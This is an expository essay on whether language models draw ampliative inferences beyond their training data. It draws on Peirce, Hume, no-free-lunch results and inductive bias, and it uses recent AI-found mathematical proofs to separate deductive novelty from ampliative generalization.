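# Are transformer language models ampliative? Inference beyond the training data

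## Deduction, ampliative inference and next-token prediction

An inference is ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee. Someone who expects the next loaf of bread to be nourishing because past loaves were is making an ampliative inference, since the next loaf could still be poisonous. Large language models learn from a finite training corpus and produce sentences that occur nowhere in it. People disagree about whether those sentences go beyond the corpus in this sense, partly because those who say yes mean different things. Their claims range from the weak one that the corpus does not entail the sentence to the stronger one that the model has found a correct explanation nobody had written down.

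### Deductive and ampliative inference

In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all the beans in this bag are white and this bean comes from the bag, then this bean is white. Anyone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion contradicts themselves. If the bag is mislabelled and some of its beans are black, the first premise is false and this bean may be black, but the inference is still deductive.

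Now suppose that nobody knows what the bag contains. Someone draws twenty beans, all white, and concludes that every bean in the bag is white. This inference is ampliative because the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true, since one of the remaining beans could be black. An ampliative inference can be strong or weak. Twenty white beans may be good evidence that the rest are white, or poor evidence if beans of different colors settle at different depths. New information can also overturn an ampliative conclusion, as a black bean on the twenty-first draw would here, whereas no added premise can make a valid deduction invalid.

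The vocabulary goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783) divided judgments into explicative ones, which only spell out what a thinker already had in mind, and ampliative ones, which add to it. "All bodies are extended" is explicative because the concept of a body already includes taking up space. "Some bodies are heavy" is ampliative because the general concept of a body doesn't include weight. Kant's more famous names for the two are "analytic" and "synthetic". Proops (2005), in *Kant's Conception of Analytic Judgment*, counts the explicative–ampliative contrast as one of four ways in which Kant seems to distinguish analytic judgments.

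Kant's use of "ampliative" differs from the definition by guarantee. He counted 7 + 5 = 12 as ampliative because the thought of adding seven and five does not contain the thought of twelve. To reach twelve, a person has to go outside the concepts, for instance by counting on from seven with the five fingers of a hand. Kant also held that the sum is necessarily true, so for him an ampliative judgment can be necessarily true. If "ampliative" means "without a guarantee", the sum is deductive, since it cannot be false given the rules of arithmetic. A computer that adds two numbers nobody has added before produces a result that is new to everyone, but the addition is not ampliative in the sense used from here on.

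### Peirce's three forms

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce applied the distinction to inferences. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), he separated deductive from ampliative inference and divided ampliative inference into two kinds. His bean example has a rule, a case and a result, and each form of inference takes two of these statements as given and concludes the third.

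| Form | Given | Also given | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the bag is white | This handful came out of the bag | This handful is white |
| Induction | This handful came out of the bag | This handful is white | Every bean in the bag is white |
| Abduction | Every bean in the bag is white | This handful is white | This handful came out of the bag |

Peirce illustrated the inference in the last row by imagining that he enters a room and finds several bags and, on the table, a handful of white beans. One of the bags turns out to hold only white beans, so the natural guess is that the handful came from that bag. The guess may be wrong, since a visitor could have brought the beans from elsewhere.

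Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to cases not yet observed, while abduction goes to a hypothesis that would explain the observation. Peirce summarized the difference as "The former classifies, the latter explains." Another of his examples, in which people find fish fossils far inland, shows the difference more clearly than the beans do. A geologist using induction would expect more fish fossils in the same layer of rock. Using abduction, the geologist would suppose that the sea once covered the land, which nobody saw happen and which is not a fact about fossils. Peirce thought abduction was the bolder and riskier step. The bean example involves a less daring abduction because the bag that explains the beans is already in the room.

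Peirce called this form "hypothesis" in 1878 and "abduction" later. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he described it as framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts, and admitted that for a while he had been so absorbed in induction that he forgot what was distinctive about abduction. Philosophers now usually require the hypothesis to be the *best* available explanation, but Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, doesn't find this notion anywhere in Peirce's writings on the subject.

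People can reach the same conclusion by different forms of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has seen many gray elephants and none of any other color. That person may conclude that all elephants are gray simply by generalizing from the sample, or may accept the conclusion because it would best explain the sample, which makes the inference abductive. The wording of a conclusion therefore doesn't show how someone reached it. This is a problem when studying language models, because the wording is often all an observer has.

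Attaching a probability to an ampliative inference does not make it deductive. If two thirds of the beans in a bag are white, it follows deductively that a bean drawn at random has a two-in-three chance of being white. Inferring that two thirds of the bag is white because two thirds of a handful is white is induction, which Peirce described as "rowing up the current of deductive sequence". A language model's raw output is a list of probabilities, and even a figure as exact as 0.7 can rest on an inference from a sample to the population it came from.

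### Hume's problem

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no argument could show that ampliative inference works. Bread has always nourished people before, but a deductive proof that it will do so tomorrow would have to show that the opposite is a contradiction. It is not a contradiction, because we can consistently conceive of nature changing its course. An argument from experience would be circular, since concluding that such inferences will succeed because they have succeeded in the past is itself an ampliative inference. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents this as a dilemma about the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The principle cannot be demonstrated, and anyone arguing for it from experience already assumes it. Hume accepted that people reason this way and attributed it to custom, the mind's habit of expecting what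 it has regularly met before. Philosophers have since proposed many solutions, though a good number of philosophers accept that there is none.

It can be proved deductively that a large random sample will probably resemble the population it was drawn from. If someone draws 1,000 beans at random from a bag that is half white, returning each bean and mixing before the next draw, the white share of the draws will fall within about four percentage points of the true share 99 times in 100. The proof assumes that the draws are random and come from the population in question. A baker who predicts that tomorrow's bread will nourish has no such guarantee, because tomorrow's bread was not in the population that past loaves were drawn from. A language model also lacks it for many of the questions people ask, since nobody chose its corpus by drawing at random from everything that users would later ask.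 The lack of a proof that a model's generalizations will hold is therefore not by itself a reason to rank them below a person's.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as layers of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a further function to the total and passes on the result. With the weights fixed, the network turns any input into an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good by some measure.

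A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It outputs, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" should assign most of the probability to "be". Nobody has to write out the correct answers, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the corpus.

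The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. At each position it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is 0 if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Suppose the list has only three tokens, "wet", "green" and "dry", and the text so far is "The lawn is". Suppose too that this opening occurs ten times in the corpus, followed by "wet" seven times, "green" twice and "dry" once. The table compares a model early in training with the same model later.

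| Next token | Times in corpus | Early probability | Early loss | Later probability | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 7 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| green | 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| dry | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Average over the ten cases | | | 0.90 | | 0.80 |

The later model does worse on the two "green" cases but better overall. No other probabilities would bring the average loss below 0.80, because it is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies.

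Gradient descent moves a model from the early column to the later one. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The network first computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the correct token is "wet", to which the early model gave 0.5, the adjustment raises the score for "wet" in proportion to the missing 0.5 and lowers the scores for "green" and "dry" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1. The training program works backward through the layers from these score changes to calculate a small change for every weight.

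Predicting text takes more than matching the frequencies in a corpus. A table of counts matches them, but it is useless for most real text, because a passage of more than a few words has usually never occurred before and so has no row in the table. A neural network adjusts the same set of weights at every position in the corpus, so training on "the lawn is wet" also shifts its predictions for "the meadow is". The finished model gives probabilities for any sequence of tokens, including sequences that nobody has written. The corpus supplies no frequencies for those sequences, and different settings of the weights can fit the corpus about equally well while giving them different probabilities.

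Nearly all large language models today are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. Attention lets the calculation at each token draw on the tokens before it, weighting each by its relevance in context. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the word "it".

This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words. It produces what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, using the same next-token loss, and after that usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own complete answers, a scoring method rates them, and the training program changes the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may derive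 from people who rank answers by how helpful or honest they are, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. Many recent models have learned in this way to write out long working before they answer, which consistently improves their performance on reasoning tasks.

Reinforcement learning adds information that the original text did not contain, namely which of the model's own attempts succeeded. Anyone who asks whether a model has gone beyond its training data therefore has to decide whether to count this information as part of that data.

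### Running the model, and the word "inference"

Training derives a language model's weights from a corpus. In ordinary use, those weights stay fixed, and the model uses them and a prompt to produce an output. The prompt consists of the user's question and any accompanying instructions or documents. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

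The software can always pick the most probable token, but more often it samples, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With the later probabilities in the table, "The lawn is" would end in "wet" about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities; at 0.5, the same three become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce contradictory answers on successive runs, so a single striking answer is weak evidence of which answers the weights make probable.

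Engineers call any such run "inference". Google's glossary defines inference for large language models as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and notes that the word has a somewhat different meaning in statistics. In the engineers' sense, a model that recites the alphabet is performing inference, although there are no premises and no conclusion. Statisticians use the word for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, which is close to what logicians call induction. The part of machine learning that most resembles statistical inference is training, which engineers do not call inference.

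Before any sampling, a language model's computation is deterministic, so the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities. Its output still need not follow deductively from its corpus, because a deterministic program can print a claim that its data don't guarantee. Suppose a program counts beans as someone draws them from a bag, and prints "all the beans in this bag are white" after twenty white ones in a row. The same draws always produce the same sentence, but the sentence may be false because there could still be a black bean in the bag.

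## What it means to call a language model ampliative

A language model is ampliative if its output goes beyond what its training corpus guarantees. The idea that language models are ampliative is common, and some critics of the technology hold it. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, attacks deep learning for treating correlations as causes, yet describes machine learning as "fundamentally about inductive inference", on the assumption that new cases resemble the training cases.

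### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The training corpus does not entail the output.
2. The model produces the output anyway.
3. The output depends on the corpus as evidence, and not by chance.
4. Therefore, the step from the corpus to the output is ampliative.

Anyone can check the second premise by running the model. The first needs care, because web text contradicts itself. One page may say a bridge opened in 1931 and another may say 1932. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a corpus read as a list of assertions would entail everything, and no model could go beyond it. It makes more sense to treat the corpus as a record of what people wrote, for example that "1931" follows "the bridge opened in" on a certain page. That record is consistent even where the pages disagree, and it entails nothing about when the bridge opened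 or what the next page about it will contain.

Alternatively, someone can assume that a consistent part of the corpus is true and ask what follows from it. Some outputs do follow. If a model has learned from one document that Ann is Bea's mother and from another that Bea is Carl's mother, its answer that Ann is Carl's grandmother is a deduction from the two. The argument's first premise is false for that answer, so it does not apply there.

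The third premise excludes accidents. An untrained network with random weights also prints strings that no corpus entails, but it has not generalized from anything. The output must also depend on evidence in the corpus, not merely vary with the corpus. A program could count the letters in a corpus and print "bread is nourishing" whenever the total is even, but the number of letters is no evidence about bread. In a language model, training to reduce the loss makes a continuation more probable because similar continuations followed similar openings in the corpus, so a corpus with different continuations would have shifted the output to match. For instance, a well-trained model uses a word more often than its synonym if the writers in its corpus did.

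### Eight kinds of oatmeal

A small example shows how little a set of data can entail about a new case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three features give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

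Suppose the taster has tried six of the eight kinds, all except the two that are both hot and bright, and disliked all six. Only four of the 256 rules fit these results.

| Rule | Hot, bright, not reeking | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| A | not tasty | not tasty |
| B | not tasty | tasty |
| C | tasty | not tasty |
| D | tasty | tasty |

For each untried bowl, two of the remaining rules predict that it is tasty and two that it isn't. Trying a seventh kind would leave two rules, one predicting that the eighth is tasty and the other that it isn't. More data does not help. With twenty features there are 1,048,576 kinds of bowl, and after tasting a million of them, the remaining rules would still split evenly on each of the 48,576 kinds left.

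In his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained that a learner can never classify a new case if it chooses rules only by whether they fit its examples. It also needs a bias, Mitchell's word for any other reason to prefer one rule over another.

Learners with different biases can make opposite predictions from the same tastings. Suppose one learner considers only eight rules: "always tasty", "never tasty", and the six rules that depend on a single feature, such as "tasty if hot". The six tastings eliminate every rule except "never tasty", so this learner predicts that both untried bowls will be bad. Another learner considers only three rules, which call a bowl tasty if it is hot and bright, hot and reeking, or bright and reeking. The tastings eliminate the last two, so this learner predicts that both untried bowls will be good.

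The same problem arises on a much larger scale for a language model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. Its successor GPT-3 trained on roughly 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) tokens, so its corpus can have contained only a minute fraction of those sequences. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but the model assigns probabilities to the next token even after those.

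### No free lunch

A learner that picks one of the four oatmeal rules is right about both untried bowls if that rule is true. It is right about one bowl under two of the other rules, and wrong about both under the last. Averaged over the four rules, it is wrong half the time, as it would be if it tossed a coin. The physicist David Wolpert proved much more general versions of this result in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he summarizes them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside their training data if every possible problem is equally likely.

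Wolpert's favorite illustration is cross-validation, in which a researcher sets aside part of the data, tests several algorithms on it and keeps the one that predicts it best. A researcher could instead keep the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that no algorithm is better than any other. They argue that treating all problems as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, a point they trace back to George Boole in 1854. If a fair coin had decided the color of each bean in a bag separately, drawing twenty white beans would not help anyone predict the color of the twenty-first. Wolpert does not recommend assuming that all problems are equally likely either, and uses the assumption only as a tool of proof. Wolpert concludes that anyone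 who expects an algorithm to do well needs an assumption about which problems it will be given.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker result that doesn't assume the equal weighting. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This weaker result is enough for the argument about language models. When a model succeeds beyond its corpus, the corpus cannot fully explain the success, because the learner's bias must also have suited the problem.

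Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one bias, a preference for simplicity, suits every problem worth solving, provided that the data have some structure that would let a computer compress them. Wolpert points out that such work assumes something about which problems are likely. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the argument does assume that the world has compressible structure. This assumption is far more modest than assuming that a single feature decides how oatmeal tastes, and it may well be true, but a corpus does not entail it.

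### How training generalizes

Philosophers who agree that neural networks generalize disagree about how they do it. Pietsch (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, argues that language models use variational induction, which learns from cases that differ. For example, someone in an unfamiliar living room flips one light switch at a time. If a lamp goes on, the switch makes a difference to that lamp, and if nothing happens, it doesn't. The method works only if everything else that might matter stays the same when they flip the switch. Enumerative induction relies on repetition, as when someone draws one white bean after another and infers that the rest are white.

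In a text, the earlier tokens correspond to the switches and the next token to the lamp. Pietsch gives four training sentences. The first says that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". The second is the same except that it has "token" in place of "word". The third changes "German" to "French" and "Hund" to "chien", and the fourth changes "dog" to "cat" and "Hund" to "Katze". A model will mispredict the last word of at least one sentence, which raises its loss, if it ignores the change from German to French or from dog to cat, or if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. Although gradient descent does not compare sentences two at a time as a person compares switches, it arrives at a similar result because weights that capture the right differences have a lower loss.

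Sometimes the data do not vary enough to show which difference matters. Suppose the corpus contained only the first sentence and one in which the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat". Three things change at once between them, so the model cannot tell from the data which of the three changes "Hund" to "chat". This is the oatmeal problem again, and the model needs some preference to choose among the possibilities. Pietsch finds one in the network's narrower layers, which force it to compress information and so favor simpler patterns.

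Pietsch argues that variety matters more than repetition, pointing out that developers look for text from as many different sources as they can, and that deleting duplicate passages speeds up training and improves the model. But the number of times a continuation occurs still affects the outcome, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. It seems more accurate to say that variation shows which earlier tokens matter and repetition determines how much probability each continuation gets.

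*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) describes training as a series of conjectures and rejections. It draws on Karl Popper, who held that no number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, although one white raven refutes the claim. It also adopts Imre Lakatos's amendment that scientists give up a hypothesis only when they have a better one. On this account, each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about which outputs go with which inputs. An update proposes a new setting, which replaces the old one if its average error on the training data is lower. In the earlier lawn example, the model with an average loss of 0.80 would falsify the one with 0.90.

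Buchholz and Raidl find three further parallels with science. The network's architecture stays fixed during training, like the instruments and background theories that scientists leave unquestioned. Averaging the error over all the examples keeps one faulty example from ruling out a good hypothesis, much as Popper required a refutation to be reproducible. Gradient descent tends to produce small weights, which they count as a preference for simple hypotheses. But they acknowledge an important difference. Scientists design new experiments to try to refute a hypothesis, whereas training usually tests every setting of the weights on the same fixed data.

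Pietsch rejects this account because gradient descent only makes small adjustments to a model and never discards it for a bold new guess. The criticism seems fair. In practice, each update also uses only a small batch of examples, and the loss on the whole corpus sometimes goes up, so training doesn't cleanly test a new hypothesis against an old one. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026) likewise contrasts neural networks with learners that choose from a preset list of hypotheses.

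Both accounts imply that the result of training is ampliative. Buchholz and Raidl themselves write that falsification "proceeds inductively", though a stricter follower of Popper would object to that wording. Miller holds in *Machine Guessing I* that nobody can distill hypotheses directly from experience, so all knowledge depends on blind conjecture, and that machine learning does not change this. On Miller's view, a trained model would be a guess that has survived criticism. Miller might not want to call the corpus evidence *for* the guess, but the corpus helped determine which guess survived, and it does not entail that guess.

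A model may also go straight from old cases to new ones without any general rule. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, calls this transduction. In a passage that Pietsch quotes, he advises researchers not to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step." Pietsch has some sympathy for this reading of large networks, given how opaque they are. Transduction is just as ampliative as generalizing, since someone who predicts that the next bean will be white, without first concluding that all of them are, can still be wrong. But if models work this way, it is misleading to say that they have learned rules.

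### Fixed calculations and hidden premises

Pietsch counts the whole path from training text to prediction as inductive. An obvious objection is that a language model only calculates, and Pietsch concedes that the step from a prompt to the model's probabilities is, strictly speaking, deductive. But the premises of that step are the prompt and the weights, and the weights already contain whatever the model has generalized from its corpus.

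Training is also a fixed calculation, but that doesn't make the model's inferences deductive. The same corpus, starting weights, order of examples and arithmetic always produce the same model. As with the bean-counting program, we can deduce from these what the machine will print, but not that it is true. If a fixed calculation were enough to make an inference deductive, human induction would be deductive too, provided that brains obey fixed laws.

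A single run can even be ampliative relative to its prompt. When a user lists a few examples and the model continues the pattern, the examples do not entail the continuation.

A subtler objection is that the argument leaves out a premise. If the learner's bias counts as one of its assumptions, its predictions do follow deductively. A standard textbook definition of inductive bias is built on this idea. In the form that the study notes *Inductive Bias* (2021) give, the bias of a learner L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every case x and every set of training examples D,

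(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D)

Here L(x, D) is the learner's classification of x after training on D, ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means that the right side follows deductively from the left. For the first oatmeal learner, B is the assertion that at most one feature decides whether oatmeal is tasty. B and the six tastings together entail that both untried bowls are bad.

The definition is sound, but any induction can be made deductive in the same way, by adding a premise. Anyone who adds the premise that all the beans in a bag have the same color can deduce from one white bean that the rest are white. The uncertainty is now in the added premise, which the beans already drawn do not entail. In the oatmeal case, the tastings fit equally well with the assumption that two features work together, which yields the opposite predictions. To guarantee the prediction, someone would have to establish B, and that faces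 Hume's problem of induction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make better use of the idea. They argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Learning theory can then justify an algorithm by showing that it does as well as can be expected with any set it is given, but the user remains responsible for choosing the set. This describes a statistician who fits a straight line because physics suggests one, but it is less clear how it applies to a language model. The model's developers choose the number of layers and their sizes, but Pietsch points out that such choices include no assumptions about language. Nobody can write out the B that would make a large model's answers follow deductively.

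### Inference without assertion

Some philosophers would deny that a language model infers anything, because it does not assert anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends a position that supports this view. Its argument depends on communicative intentions, which are speakers' intentions to get something across with words. If a model's sentences have no meaning, they cannot mean anything that goes beyond the corpus.

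Yet the same paper accepts that people can use these outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge, which is enough for the argument about ampliative inference. A reader who sees "this bowl will not be tasty" and believes it now has a belief that the six tastings don't entail, and can check it by tasting the bowl. The model's probabilities don't depend on a reader's interpretation, and they can be accurate or inaccurate even if no one intended to communicate anything.

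Rothschild discusses learning at a "subpersonal" level, meaning the computations that might underlie an ability rather than conscious thoughts. The claim that models are ampliative is also about this level. Readers who reserve "inference" for someone who takes one thought to support another can say "ampliative generalization" instead, since the choice of term doesn't affect any experimental result.

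### The weak, middle and strong claims

The remaining objection is that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to linear regression, which is about two centuries old. Suppose someone fits a straight line to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and uses it to predict a value of 8 at x = 4. The points do not entail this prediction, since the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three and gives 14 at x = 4. The prediction still depends on the points as evidence, so linear regression is ampliative.

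A table of word counts with a slight correction is also ampliative. In the lawn example, with its ten occurrences of "The lawn is", suppose the list of tokens also includes "dead", which never followed. The raw counts give it a probability of 0. Adding one to every count raises that to 1/14, or about 0.07, and lowers "wet" from 0.7 to 8/14, or about 0.57. The correction resembles Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) presents as a famous example of his work. After twenty white beans in a row, the rule gives a probability of 21/22 that the next one is white.

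This objection is correct. Being ampliative is not an achievement, since a bad guess from the data is as ampliative as a good one. People who argue about whether language models go beyond their training data usually mean something more, and it helps to separate three claims.

| Claim | Content | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Language models produce statements and predictions that their training corpus does not entail. | An output that depends on the corpus as evidence but does not follow from it |
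| Middle | Those outputs are right systematically, because the model has learned rules that hold beyond the corpus. | Reliable success on new cases, plus evidence that rules and not copying produced it |
| Strong | Models can also form new concepts or explanatory hypotheses that the corpus lacks and that prove correct. | A hypothesis that is absent from the corpus and later passes a test |

The three premises establish only the weak claim. An invented title for a nonexistent book supports that claim as much as a correct forecast does, but it counts against the middle claim.

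The corrected word counts satisfy the weak claim but do poorly on the middle one. They give the same probability to every token that never followed "The lawn is", so "dead" is assigned the same probability as "seventeen". A regression line can satisfy the middle claim within a small domain. If a spring stretches in proportion to its load, a line fitted to three loads will correctly predict the stretch for a fourth. The middle claim is more interesting for language models because they answer questions on so many subjects, and because nobody specified in advance what form the rules would take.

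Pietsch defends a version of the middle claim, that models "infer generalized laws", and cites their success with new queries. That success is good evidence that the outputs are often right, but weaker evidence about why they are right, since a model might have found an answer in its corpus or, as in Vapnik's transduction, moved from old cases to a new one without a rule.

One can also accept much of the middle claim but reject the strong one. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* describes a position paper in which the AI researcher Tom Zahavy argues that today's systems are increasingly capable of induction and deduction but still largely lack abduction. His main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity worked so well that minimizing prediction error would have given little reason to replace it. The theory's prediction of Mercury's orbit was slightly off, but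 in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed correcting this by slightly changing the exponent in Newton's law, which required no new idea about space or time.

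## New results from calculation and proof

Suppose someone picks two twenty-digit numbers at random and multiplies them. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs, far more than all the world's computers have ever multiplied, so the product is almost certainly new to everyone. It is not ampliative, because the times table and the rules for carrying determine every digit, and a language model's training data contains many explanations of both. An ampliative conclusion can also be old, such as the expectation that bread will nourish us, which people have held for thousands of years.

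A popular argument that AI creates knowledge relies on cases like the multiplication example. Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, so a model that multiplies the two numbers correctly and shows its working creates knowledge by giving the user a justified true belief that nobody had before. The argument works under that definition, but it applies equally to a calculator. Skeptics are usually asking a different question, such as whether a model could come up with negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them. That question concerns the strong claim, and multiplication examples can't answer it.

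### The scandal of deduction

It is hard to say what anyone learns from a deduction. In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. "This bean is white" rules out every other color, but "this bean is white or not white" rules out nothing, so it carries no information. Theorems of pure logic carry none either, because they are true in every possibility, and the conclusion of a valid deduction never carries more information than its premises. By this measure, nobody learns anything from a proof. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), adapting C. D. Broad's remark that the unsolved problem of induction was the scandal of philosophy.

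Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. A logician can list every kind of world that can be described with a limited number of nested phrases such as "for everyone there is someone who". Hintikka called the amount of nesting the depth. Some of the descriptions contain contradictions that emerge only when the logician spells them out at greater depth. Similarly, floor tiles can fit together for the first few rows even though no arrangement of them covers the whole floor.

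Surface information is calculated by treating a description as possible until a contradiction in it has been found, while depth information is calculated from only the consistent descriptions. A deduction can increase surface information by exposing a hidden contradiction and so ruling out a description, but it cannot increase depth information, which already excludes that description. No general procedure can calculate depth information, because it could also be used to decide whether any sentence of first-order logic is a theorem, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

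Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that Hintikka's measure shows no gain from deductions in propositional logic, which uses only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". Yet these deductions can be very hard. The obvious way to check a formula built from 100 separate statements is to try every combination of true and false, about 10³⁰ in all. The objection suggests that the work needed to reach a conclusion matters more than its depth. Whichever matters more, a reasoner with limited time can learn something new from a deduction that doesn't go beyond what the premises guarantee.

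### The proofs of 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number with real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

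The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They also ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland, who recorded such checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found that the theorem depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as one. Michael Rubinstein got the same result in a separate check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*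 (2026).

Lean's developers publish these axioms with the language, so Claude's corpus almost certainly contained them. Anyone who accepts them and Lean's rules of inference is already committed to the Riemann hypothesis. The most famous AI result so far is therefore no more ampliative than the product of two large numbers, because even before anyone had found the proof, the hypothesis was in the corpus's deductive closure, which is everything that follows deductively from the statements in the corpus.

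Many other results are in the same position. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and finds no precedent for this in the history of science. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of these were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs. Both kinds of result are deductive. A counterexample may take a long search to find, but once it is found, it follows that the general statement is false.

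A reader's confidence in a proof can still depend on ampliative inference. David Hume pointed out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that although the rules of mathematics are certain, people make mistakes in applying them, so they trust a long calculation only as far as experience supports. Nobody can read 17 million lines with full attention. People believe the proof because several independent programs accepted it and such programs are very reliable. This is excellent evidence that the proof is valid, but it doesn't guarantee it.

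A model could also go beyond the deductive closure by proposing a new axiom. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some questions about whole numbers undecided. He later suggested that mathematicians might accept a new axiom because its consequences were so fruitful, which would be an ampliative inference. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't need any new axioms.

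### Guessing on the way to a proof

Finding a proof is different from checking one. The mathematician George Pólya wrote *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) about the guesses that come before a proof. In his simplest pattern of reasoning, if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. This is a fallacy as a deduction, but mathematicians rely on it constantly.

Pólya's best-known example is Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, whose denominators are the square numbers. Euler had calculated that the total was about 1.644934 but did not know its exact value. A polynomial can be rebuilt from its zeros, and Euler treated the sine function as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many zeros. This gave π²/6, which is also about 1.644934. Euler had no guarantee that a rule for polynomials would work for sine, so he tested the method on another series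 whose sum was already known. It gave the correct value, which made him more confident, and he later found a proof.

The definition of "ampliative" is hard to apply to mathematics because a mathematical truth cannot be false, so no argument for one can have true premises and a false conclusion. Taken literally, the definition makes even a lucky guess at a theorem deductive. The solution is to ask whether the kind of step the reasoner took can lead from truths to a falsehood in other cases. Generalizing from examples can do this. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Until November 2026, mathematicians' confidence in the Riemann hypothesis rested partly on a similar generalization, since computers had checked trillions of zeros and found no exception.

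In another famous case, the generalization was wrong. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs from four points. In square grids with the right spacing, the number of pairs per point keeps growing as the grid gets larger, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs is n raised to a power that shrinks toward 1 as n grows. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, note that perhaps most experts believed it. An internal OpenAI model proved it false by constructing larger and larger sets of points for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In the simplified version that the mathematicians worked out, that amount is only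 about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

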